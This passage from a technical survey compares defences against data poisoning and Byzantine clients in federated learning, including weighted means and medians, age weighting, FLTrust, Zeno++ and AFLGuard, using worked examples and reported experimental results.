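They recommend the mean when clients' data differ enough, or when the attack's disturbance $A$ is comparable to the differences $\xi$ among honest clients. The second condition would be hard for a server to check, because measuring $A$ requires knowing which clients are poisoned.

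### Attackers who can change more than the labels

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked whether defending against Byzantine clients is excessive when attackers can only poison data, and answered no. For a broad class of losses, they proved that data poisoning by $f$ of $n$ clients can force an error of order

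$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu},$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the average squared difference between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and $\mu$ is a measure of the loss's curvature. A trimmed mean combined with worker momentum achieves an error of the same order even against Byzantine clients. The stronger defence therefore costs nothing in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

The two papers differ mainly in what the attacker can change. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker replace a client's entire dataset, including the features. The client's gradients then have no fixed limit, so $A$ can be arbitrarily large and the guarantee for the mean no longer holds. Peng and colleagues let the attacker change only the labels.

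The error grows with $f/n$ in one paper and with its square in the other because they measure skew differently. Farhadkhani and colleagues use an average, which allows a small group of honest clients to differ greatly from the rest. In their worst case, a fraction $f/n$ of clients is unusual, and the largest squared difference $\xi^2$ is about $n/f$ times the average $\zeta^2$. Substituting this into $\delta^2\xi^2$ gives $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$, so the results agree.

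If poison is instead spread thinly, so that every client has the same small fraction of corrupted examples, the error depends on the noise within each client's data and not on the differences between clients. When data is skewed across clients, a few fully poisoned clients therefore do more harm than many slightly poisoned ones with the same total amount of corrupted data.

Robust rules may also cope better with poisoned data than with Byzantine clients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) examines generalisation, which is how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. Its bounds for robust training grow with $\sqrt{\kappa}$ under Byzantine attacks but with $f/(n-f)$ under data poisoning, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness coefficient and $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad. With five bad clients out of 25, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is at least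 0.58, while $f/(n-f)$ is 0.25. According to the paper, the weakness of the poisoning attacks researchers use cannot fully explain the gap.

### Weighted means without a server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the analysis in January 2026 to gossip networks, where clients average models with their neighbours instead of using a server. The weights in these averages come from the shape of the network. In the experiments, two neighbouring clients $i$ and $j$ give each other a weight of

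$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{\max\{N_i, N_j\}+1},$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are their numbers of neighbours, and each client gives the remaining weight to its own model. A client with two neighbours and a client with four therefore give each other a weight of 1/5. The weights do not depend on age, attendance, data volume or trust.

The weights each client gives add up to 1, as do the weights it receives. Mixing therefore leaves the average of all models unchanged, and every client's gradient counts equally in that average. The error that remains after long training is of order $\delta^2A^2$ for any network shape, as it is with a server.

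Robust rules depend on the fraction of poisoned clients in each neighbourhood. If one client in ten is poisoned overall but supplies a third of the models that some honest client receives, the relevant fraction for the best such rule is 1/3, not 1/10. With $A$ and $\xi$ of the same order, that rule's error is about 11 times that of the weighted mean, ignoring constants. Robust rules can also lose their guarantee completely if the poisoned client is the only link between two groups of honest clients.

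Experiments with softmax regression on MNIST and a larger network on CIFAR-100 mostly followed this pattern. When each client held its own classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule in two sparse networks and among the best in a densely connected one. With randomly divided data, robust rules did better in one of the sparse networks. The weighted mean also did worse than the robust rules on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, when the data had little or no skew. With strong skew, it came second to RFA, a rule based on the geometric median, and stayed in the top three with one, two or three poisoned clients out of ten.

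### From equal weights to age weights

Averaging is therefore a reasonable starting point if attackers can change only labels and clients' data differ a lot. Age weighting still averages the updates, but with different weights. If it reduces the poisoned clients' share of the total weight, it limits the damage, because clients that can change only labels cannot compensate by sending larger updates.

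If the 30 fast clients in the AWU experiment had held wrong labels, AWU would have cut their maximum pull by about four fifths, but it would have increased the maximum pull of poisoned clients if they had been the slow ones. The theorems give no reason to expect poisoned clients to be fast, and neither paper studies weights based on attendance.

The guarantees also assume that every client contributes to every step and that all clients have equal overall influence. A deadline breaks the first assumption, so the relevant fraction is the poisoned clients' share of the updates that arrive. Weighting by squared age breaks the second assumption. It can also move the honest clients' weighted average away from their plain average by up to $\xi$ in a single round, even when no clients are poisoned. Weights of $1/p_n$, which aim to give every client equal influence over time, are closer to what the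 theorems cover.

Bounded updates alone do not make averaging safe. The clients with copied zeros had correct labels, so their gradients were bounded like other clients' gradients, but plain averaging still collapsed when these clients had too much weight.

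## Combining weights with robust aggregation

A server can weight clients' updates and also limit the effect of extreme ones by taking a weighted median instead of a weighted average. Dahan and Levy's *Weight for Robustness* develops a theory of weighted robust aggregation for asynchronous training on identically distributed data. It gives the most weight to the clients that report most often, the opposite of age weighting, but its condition for robustness applies to any set of weights.

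### Byzantine updates and Byzantine workers

Most guarantees for robust rules assume a limit on the fraction of Byzantine workers ("worker" is this literature's term for a client). That makes sense in synchronous training if every worker sends one vector per round. In asynchronous training, workers can send updates at different rates, so the number of Byzantine workers is a poor measure of their influence. If one worker in ten is Byzantine and works nine times as fast as each of the others, it sends half of all updates. If six workers in ten are Byzantine but each sends one update for every ten from each honest worker, together they send 13%.

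Dahan and Levy therefore assume that, at every point in training, Byzantine workers have sent at most a fraction $\lambda < 1/2$ of the updates so far. Byzantine workers can violate this assumption by sending more updates. Otsuka and colleagues, who proposed Throttle, object that the assumption avoids the main difficulty of asynchronous training. In their tests of such flooding, five Byzantine clients sent up to 94% of all updates.

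### A weighted median

Dahan and Levy's server stores the latest vector from each worker and recombines all the stored vectors whenever a new one arrives. A worker's weight is the number of updates it has sent.

For each model parameter, the weighted coordinate-wise median sorts the workers' values and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest value. It returns the first value at which the running total exceeds half of the total weight. In this example, workers C, D and E are Byzantine:

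| Worker | Value | Updates sent | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 25 | 65 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| E | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The ordinary median is 100, because three of the five workers sent that value. The weighted median is 3, because the running total of the weights passes 50 at worker B. But weighting can also help an attacker. If four honest workers had sent ten updates each and one Byzantine worker had sent 60 updates, the ordinary median would be an honest value and the weighted median would be the attacker's.

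The weighted geometric median is the point $y$ that minimises $\sum_i s_i \lVert y - x_i \rVert$, where $x_i$ is worker $i$'s vector and $s_i$ is its weight. With a single parameter, it is the weighted median.

Both medians ignore much of what honest workers send, so Dahan and Levy add a centred trimming step. The server takes one of the medians as a centre, keeps the closest vectors until they hold a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the weight, and averages them. With $\lambda = 0.35$ in the example, it keeps 65 units of weight, all from honest workers, and returns $(25 \times 3 + 40 \times 2)/65 = 2.38$, the exact weighted average of the honest values. If the server overestimates $\lambda$ at 0.4, it gives A a weight of 35 instead of 40 and returns 2.42. Underestimating $\lambda$ at 0.2 does more harm, because the server then includes 15 units of Byzantine weight and returns 20.7.

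### The one-half condition and the error constants

The general definition starts from a condition on the weights. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of honest workers and there are $m$ workers in all, then

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}} s_i \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i, \qquad \lambda < \tfrac12.$$

Dishonest workers thus hold less than half of the weight, however many of them there are. A rule with output $\hat x$ is weighted robust with constant $c_\lambda$ if, whenever this condition holds,

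$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x - \bar x_{\mathcal{G}}\rVert^2 \le c_\lambda\,\rho^2.$$

Here $\bar x_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the weighted average of the honest vectors, and $\rho^2$ is the weighted average of their expected squared distances from it.

Dahan and Levy prove that $c_\lambda = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$ for both medians. Trimming around the output of a rule with this constant gives a new rule with a constant of at most $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$.

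| Dishonest weight | Either median | With trimming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 13.6 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 73 |
| 40% | 9.00 | 240 |

The constant for the medians never falls below 1, even without an attack, while the constant with trimming shrinks to zero as the dishonest workers' share of the weight does, which makes trimming order-optimal. But because of the factor of 60, trimming's proven constant is smaller than the medians' only when dishonest workers hold less than about 0.8% of the weight. At realistic levels of attack, the evidence for trimming therefore comes from experiments.

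### Why frequent workers get more weight

In Dahan and Levy's method, a worker sends a form of momentum that averages over all its past gradients. Before adding a new gradient, the worker corrects the old average for changes in the model by computing the gradient of the same training example at both the old and the new model. The noise in the average then shrinks in proportion to the number of updates the worker has sent.

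Suppose one worker has averaged 90 gradients and another has averaged 10, and a single gradient has a noise variance of 1. Their averages have variances of 1/90 and 1/10. Weighting the two equally gives a variance of 0.028, while weights of 90 and 10 reduce it to 0.010, the same as for one worker with 100 gradients. When all workers draw from the same data, the frequent worker has a better estimate of the same quantity, so it should count for more.

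Weights proportional to age would reverse the ratio. If the first worker reported in nine rounds out of ten and the second in one, their average ages on reporting would be 1.1 and 10, which gives weights of about 1 to 9. Combining the two momentum vectors with those weights would give a variance of 0.081, eight times the minimum. The extra noise might be acceptable because the second worker's data may differ from the first's. Liyanaarachchi and colleagues reason that when a client is absent for several rounds, the model drifts away from that client's optimum. More gradients from the first worker would not correct that drift, and weighting by update count would make it worse.

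For convex losses, the weights and the momentum together give this guarantee after $T$ updates:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_T)] - f^* = O\!\left(\frac{D}{T}\Big(G^* + LD\,\bar\tau\sqrt{1+c_\lambda}\Big) + D\,\tilde\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1+m\,c_\lambda}{T}}\right).$$

$D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed models, $L$ limits how fast gradients change, $G^*$ is the gradient's size at the best model, $\bar\tau$ is the longest current delay, averaged over training, and $\tilde\sigma$ combines gradient noise with variation in each worker's delays. The error goes to zero despite the attackers because the honest vectors converge on one another, so the attackers' vectors can differ from them less and less without standing out. Dahan and Levy say that no earlier method for asynchronous Byzantine training achieved this.

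Attackers still slow training down. With 17 workers and $c_\lambda = 3.06$, the factor $\sqrt{1+m\,c_\lambda}$ is 7.3, so training would need about 53 times as many updates to make the second term as small as it is with $c_\lambda = 0$.

### What the experiments tested

Dahan and Levy compared weighted and unweighted medians with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The fastest of the nine honest workers sent 81 times as many updates as the slowest. The Byzantine workers flipped labels or reversed the sign of their vectors, and were meant to send 30% or 40% of the updates. Averaged over three runs, models trained with the weighted medians were consistently more accurate on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

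This setting favours weighting by update count, because the Byzantine workers were slower on average than the honest ones. They made up 47% of workers, so an unweighted median was close to its limit and had a proven constant of 81. Their share of the weight was set to 40%, which gives a constant of 9. The actual share was probably lower, because Otsuka and colleagues, who reused the code, report that it rounds a setting of 40% to one update in three, which gives a constant of 4.

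The gain probably comes more from giving Byzantine workers less weight than from less noisy vectors. In the theory, workers average their gradients over their whole history, but the experiments used a fixed momentum setting that covers only about the last four gradients. After a few updates, a frequent worker's vector was therefore hardly less noisy than a rare worker's, although it was usually fresher.

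Other tests used nine workers, and those on handwritten digits included a very fast Byzantine worker. In these tests, trimming could improve both medians, and Dahan and Levy's form of momentum did about as well as the standard one. Dahan and Levy did not compare weighted and unweighted medians with the fast attacker present, where weighting by update count should do harm.

### Defences that limit fast workers

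Kardam (Damaskinos et al., 2018) was the first defence for asynchronous Byzantine training. It estimates how quickly each worker's gradient changes as the model changes, and rejects gradients that change suspiciously fast. A second filter limits how many updates in a row can come from the same worker. Kardam also gives stale updates less weight. It works only if fewer than a third of workers are Byzantine, according to *Zeno++* (2019), which proposes a competing method.

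The filters also reject updates from honest clients. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls the frequency filter too harsh for asynchronous systems. In Otsuka and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, Kardam reached 70.3% accuracy with no attack, while the other methods reached about 99%.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) assigns each worker to one of several buffers on the server. Each buffer averages the gradients it receives. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the buffer averages and empties the buffers. A worker can therefore corrupt only one buffer, however often it sends. If the robust rule is a median, Yang and Li recommend $2r+1$ buffers to withstand $r$ Byzantine workers.

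This counts workers instead of updates, so flooding does not break the guarantee. However, a fast Byzantine worker can outweigh the honest workers that share its buffer, and the server must wait for the slowest buffer. If the wait is too long, the server redistributes the active workers among the buffers. With 30 Byzantine clients among 100, the server would need 61 buffers, and 22 of them would each depend on a single client. The proven error bound also includes a term that grows with data skew and does not disappear with more training.

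Throttle is the existing method closest to combining age weighting with a robust rule, because it gives less weight to repeated updates from the same client. It also applies centred clipping to each client's first update in a round, using the average of the previous round's first updates as the reference point, and ordinary clipping to later updates. In the settings that Otsuka and colleagues tested under attack, their error bound exceeds the largest possible squared gradient, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

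The one clear exception in those experiments was an attack that sends the honest average multiplied by −6. Throttle's two versions reached 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy against it, while Dahan and Levy's method with a weighted geometric median reached 94.0% and the buffered method with worker momentum reached 96.0%. Throttle did better than Dahan and Levy's geometric-median version under flooding.

### Age weights in a robust rule

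Dahan and Levy's definition does not restrict the source of the weights. They suggest batch sizes as another possible source, and ages would also qualify. No one appears to have tested a robust rule with age weights, so the following calculation, based on the AWU experiment, is untested.

With 30 fast biased clients among 100, the biased group holds about 52% of the weight if every update counts equally, which breaks the one-half condition. Weighting by squared age cuts the group's share to about 10%, or 22% if the server reads ages at the end of the round, both well below one half. The condition must also hold in each round separately. It would fail only if the ordinary clients' total weight fell from its average of 274 to 30 or less, which should happen in fewer than one round in 10,000.

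Suppose every ordinary client sends 2 and every fast client sends 12. A median that counts every update equally would usually return 12, because fast clients send most of the updates. An age-weighted median would return 2. If the fast clients were Byzantine and sent 1,000, the age-weighted average would be about 100, but the age-weighted median would still be 2. The weights give honest clients most of the total weight, and the median then doesn't depend on the size of the outliers, whereas the average used by AWU alone does.

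Clients that withhold updates to gain weight are more dangerous here than under AWU. Five clients that return together after ten rounds can hold 57% of the weight in that round. This would move an average 57% of the way towards their value, but it would move a median all the way. Making weights proportional to age instead of squared age would reduce this risk. The table shows each group's share of the weight in a round when it responds, with ages capped at ten.

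| Weight of an update | 30 fast biased clients | Five clients that return together every tenth round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 52% | 12% |
| Age | 30% | 35% |
| Age squared | 10% | 57% |

Only weights proportional to age keep both groups below half of the total weight. With a plain average, accuracy collapsed when the share reached about 30%, but a robust rule can in principle withstand a share of that size. About ten clients returning together would still hold a majority of the weight.

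### What skewed data would break

These calculations assume that honest clients send similar vectors, but in the AWU experiment each ordinary client held a single digit. In the earlier example with one parameter per digit, each of these clients sends 9 for its own digit and 0 for the others, so their average is 1 for each of the nine digits. When updates are weighted by squared age, the clients with any one digit hold about a tenth of the weight, so the weighted coordinate-wise median is 0 for every parameter and the model learns nothing.

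This failure is consistent with the guarantee. The honest vectors have a mean squared distance of 72 from their average, and with 10% dishonest weight the constant is about 1.27, so the guarantee allows a squared error of up to about 91. Returning all zeros gives a squared error of only 9. Real networks share parameters between digits, so the damage would probably be less complete. Still, the biased clients hold about the same weight as the clients with any other digit, and their vectors are no further from the rest, so a robust rule would have no good basis for removing them in particular.

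The convergence result would fail too. It requires the differences between honest vectors to shrink as workers average more gradients, but averaging does not remove differences that come from the data. It also assumes that delays are independent of the data, whereas age weighting is most useful when slow clients hold examples that fast ones lack. Even a perfect weighted robust rule would return the weighted average of the honest vectors, which squared ages tilt towards slow clients.

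Another approach is to learn the weights instead of setting them from attendance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) alternates between adjusting the clients' weights and adjusting the model to minimise the same objective. The paper proves that training under attack converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and tests the method against five attacks on two datasets with different amounts of skew.

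## When most clients are biased: checking updates against trusted data

Robust rules, weighted or not, need honest clients to hold more than half of the weight. The error constant that Dahan and Levy proved for weighted medians rises to about 650 when dishonest clients hold 49% of the weight. When dishonest clients hold more than half, no rule that uses only the clients' updates can offer a guarantee.

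Suppose six of ten clients send updates that fit the value 12, and four send updates that fit 2. The right answer is 2 if the six have corrupted data, and 12 if the four do. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is at least 5 away from the truth in one of them. A rule can therefore be guaranteed to handle four bad clients out of ten, but not six as well.

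FoolsGold gets around this only by assuming that fake clients resemble one another more than honest clients do.

Client ages do not show which group has the bad data. If both groups respond equally often, their ages are similar. If the six respond in every round and the four only occasionally, the ages separate the groups but still do not show whether the fast or the slow clients are biased. AWU in effect favors the slow clients. Even when the slow clients have the good data, fast biased clients regain a majority of the weight once they make up about 80% of clients.

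Weighting by age also depends on the server knowing which client sent each update. *Zeno++* points out that a Byzantine worker can send updates under another worker's name. A server that weights by age would then give an attacker posing as a long-absent client that client's large weight. Checking for duplicate names would not help, because the real client is not sending updates.

To do better, the server needs information that does not come from the clients, such as a small set of examples that it trusts.

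### How FLTrust scores an update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that earlier robust rules fail because they have "no root of trust", since any client could be malicious. In their method, the server holds a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, which has 100 examples in most of their tests. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends out the current model and also trains a copy on the root dataset, which gives a reference update $g_0$.
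2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each client's update $g_i$ and the reference, which is negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.
3. The client's trust score is $c_i$, or zero if $c_i$ is negative.
4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)}.$$

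For example, suppose the model has two parameters and the reference update is (2, 0). Three of the five clients are malicious.

| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest A | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Honest B | (3, −4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Each malicious client | (−100, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |

The result is (1.43, 0), whereas a plain average would give (−58.6, −0.2). Attackers that know the rule can do better by sending (3, 4), which has a trust score of 0.6 and changes the result to (1.3, 0.9). This turns the step sideways, but the attackers cannot reverse it or make it longer than the server's own update.

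Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that holds for any number of malicious clients. Because it holds even when every client is malicious, the guarantee must come from the root dataset and not from the clients' data. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples. The proof assumes a convex loss, and that the root dataset and the clients' data come from the same distribution.

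The evidence that clients improve the model is therefore experimental. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

### How much FLTrust tolerates

In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and most of the datasets were moderately skewed. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack. Across five attacks, the highest error rates were 90% for plain averaging and Krum, 82% for the median, 72% for the trimmed mean and 20% for FLTrust.

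Cao and colleagues then raised the share of malicious clients. They report that, on skewed digits, FLTrust with up to 90% malicious clients stayed about as accurate as averaging with no attack. Krum failed at 10% under an attack designed for it, and the median and trimmed mean failed at 40%. Across all six datasets, under an attack designed for FLTrust, it withstood only up to between 40% and 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

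The composition of the root dataset mattered much more than its size. In tests with 50 to 500 examples, 100 were enough, and using more helped only slightly. The table shows error rates in per cent as a growing share of the root examples comes from a single class. In the rows with an attack, 20% of clients are malicious. Both datasets have ten classes, so a 10% share is an even mix.

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
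| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, no attack | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| Digits, attack designed for FLTrust | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

A moderately lopsided root dataset does little harm, but a very lopsided one can ruin the model even when every client is honest.

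### Zeno++ and AFLGuard

In fully asynchronous training, where the server has no round of updates to compare, Zeno++ and AFLGuard use trusted data to accept or reject each update as it arrives.

Zeno++ estimates whether an update would reduce the loss on the server's data. The server computes a gradient $v$ on that data, refreshes it every ten or so updates, and rescales each incoming gradient $g$ to the length of $v$. It accepts $g$ if

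$$\gamma\,\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ set the strictness. With the values in *Zeno++*, this means that the cosine similarity must be at least $0.02 - 0.1/\lVert v\rVert^2$, so the server accepts roughly those gradients that point in the same general direction as its own.

The tests used CIFAR-10, ten workers and 2,500 trusted images. When eight Byzantine workers reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten, Zeno++ still made reasonable progress, while ordinary asynchronous training and Kardam failed. But Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest gradients, even though the workers' data were not skewed.

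Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, argue that delays and differences in data can make an honest update point away from the server's. Their server accepts an update $g_i$ if it is close enough to the server's own update $g_s$:

$$\lVert g_i - g_s\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert g_s\rVert.$$

This tests length as well as direction, and the server applies accepted updates without rescaling them. In their comparison, 20% of clients were malicious and the server had 100 trusted examples, half of them from one class. These are the error rates in per cent:

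| Dataset and attack | No defence | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, no attack | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Digits, attack designed for AFLGuard | 91 | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 26 | 41 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 40 | 53 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for AFLGuard | 90 | 82 | 36 |

On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, Zeno++ did worse than no defence at all, but it had far less trusted data in this comparison than in its own tests. AFLGuard also had some extra help, because Fang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using another 200 clean examples that did represent the overall data.

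It is less clear that AFLGuard can withstand a malicious majority. The theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but its bound is only useful if $\lambda$ is below 1, and the experiments used 1.5 and 1.8. At 1.5, the server accepts an update directly opposite to its own if it is at most half the length. If honest clients all sent the same update as the server's, attackers could push the model steadily backwards by sending more than two thirds of the updates. At 1.8, they would need about 56%. The tests on digits included at most 45% malicious clients.

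### Who supplies the trusted data

Dahan and Levy say that needing a trusted dataset makes Zeno++ and AFLGuard less practical. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) calls this requirement a strong assumption and a privacy problem, and proposes a clustering-based method that needs no data on the server. But by the symmetry argument, a method without trusted data must assume something else about the honest clients, such as that they are a majority.

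Supporters reply that 100 examples are cheap to collect and need not come from users. Cao and colleagues note that Google had employees type on its keyboard, and they suggest hiring people to label digits. Collecting data this way addresses the privacy objection better than the problem of skew, because a company's employees may not write like its users. The root dataset is also a single point of failure, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not work if an insider poisons it. The server also has to compare each client's update with its own, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

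Honest minorities can also lose their influence. If the reference update is (2, 0) and a client with a rare dialect sends (0, 5), its trust score is zero, just as if it were malicious. Adding examples of the dialect to the root dataset can fix this, but only if the people who assemble the dataset know the dialect exists. With trusted data, the people who choose the examples therefore decide whose data counts, rather than the majority of clients.

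Some newer methods try to soften this. Xiao and colleagues adjust unusual updates instead of discarding them. In the basic form of their method, the server or client replaces an update $g$ with

$$(1-\theta)\,g + \theta\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,r, \qquad \theta = c\,(1 - \cos(g, r)),$$

where $r$ is a reference direction and $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.5$, an update at right angles to the reference keeps half of its own content. With $c = 1$, it keeps none. The version for Byzantine clients takes its reference from a root dataset. Xiao and colleagues report that it did better than FLTrust with very skewed data and many malicious workers, and they prove convergence under a looser limit on the share of malicious workers than is usual.

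In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a fairness test. Their server enlarges a small clean dataset with synthetic examples and trains a reference model on it. It then scores each client on how far its update is from the reference and how equally the client's model treats groups such as men and women. They report that this preserved accuracy and fairness against attackers who falsified sensitive attributes and added noise to updates. The fairness test can only protect groups that the server's data identifies, and the synthetic examples may repeat gaps in the real ones.

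Other recent work avoids trusted data. *SecureAFL* (2026) discards anomalous updates, estimates what absent clients would have sent and takes a coordinate-wise median. The median cannot by itself overcome a majority of clients whose updates are wrong in the same way. In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in data and devices undermine existing asynchronous defences that look for similar models or consistent updates over time.

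### How many clients an attacker could control

Malicious majorities may be rare in large systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that research on attacks that lower overall accuracy usually assumed 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each. An attacker could instead rent a botnet or hijack a popular app, but would still have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software.

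Four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, estimate that attackers could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients if they can only poison data, and 0.01% if they control the updates. These figures come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements. They also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, the threat that FoolsGold addresses.

At those levels, even plain averaging reached fairly high accuracy. The table gives the percentages from the paper's summary:

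| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients with poisoned data | 0.01% sending arbitrary updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

For FEMNIST, the paper's detailed results give different losses, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for arbitrary updates.

The last column probably makes plain averaging look safer than it is, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy a model reached at any point in training. They note that a single arbitrary update can stop a model from learning further under plain averaging. In their tests the server picked 25 to 50 clients per round, so with 0.01% of clients compromised, it would pick a compromised one about once every 200 to 400 rounds. A server that picks 300 phones per round would do so about once every 33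 rounds. The operator would need clean data to measure the model's accuracy and keep its best version.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. With clipping, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

Later attacks show the limits of these findings but do not refute them. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, such as the one that defeated clipping in *Hammer and Anvil*. But attackers made up 5% of clients in that study and 20% in the 2026 tests by Mouri and colleagues, both far above the estimates for real systems. Neither study measured how many clients an attacker can control in a working system.

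In a small federation of ten hospitals, by contrast, one compromised hospital is already 10% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct tampering unlikely there, because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging.

### Honest clients with biased data

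The cost of compromising phones limits how many clients an attacker can control, but honest clients with biased data can be a majority even if no one is attacking the system. A faulty software update could mislabel examples on every phone that installs it, and most of the phones that meet a system's conditions for training may belong to people in a few countries.

FLTrust's trust scores may not detect such clients at first. In the simple model with one parameter per digit, the clients with copied zeros in the AWU experiment would get the same score as the others if the root dataset is balanced. The reference update is then equally large for all ten digits, while each client's update affects only its own digit, so every client has the same cosine similarity to the reference, $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The 30 biased clients would still hold about 52% of the weight, as they do under plain averaging.

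In later rounds, trusted data could correct this. Once the model predicted 0 too often, the server's update would lower the score for 0. The biased clients' updates would point the other way on that parameter, so the server would trust them less until the predictions were balanced again. Unlike age weighting, this correction would not require the biased clients to be fast or in the minority, though no one appears to have tested it on this case. But if the root dataset had no zeros, the server's update would never raise the score for 0, and the model might not learn the digit at all.
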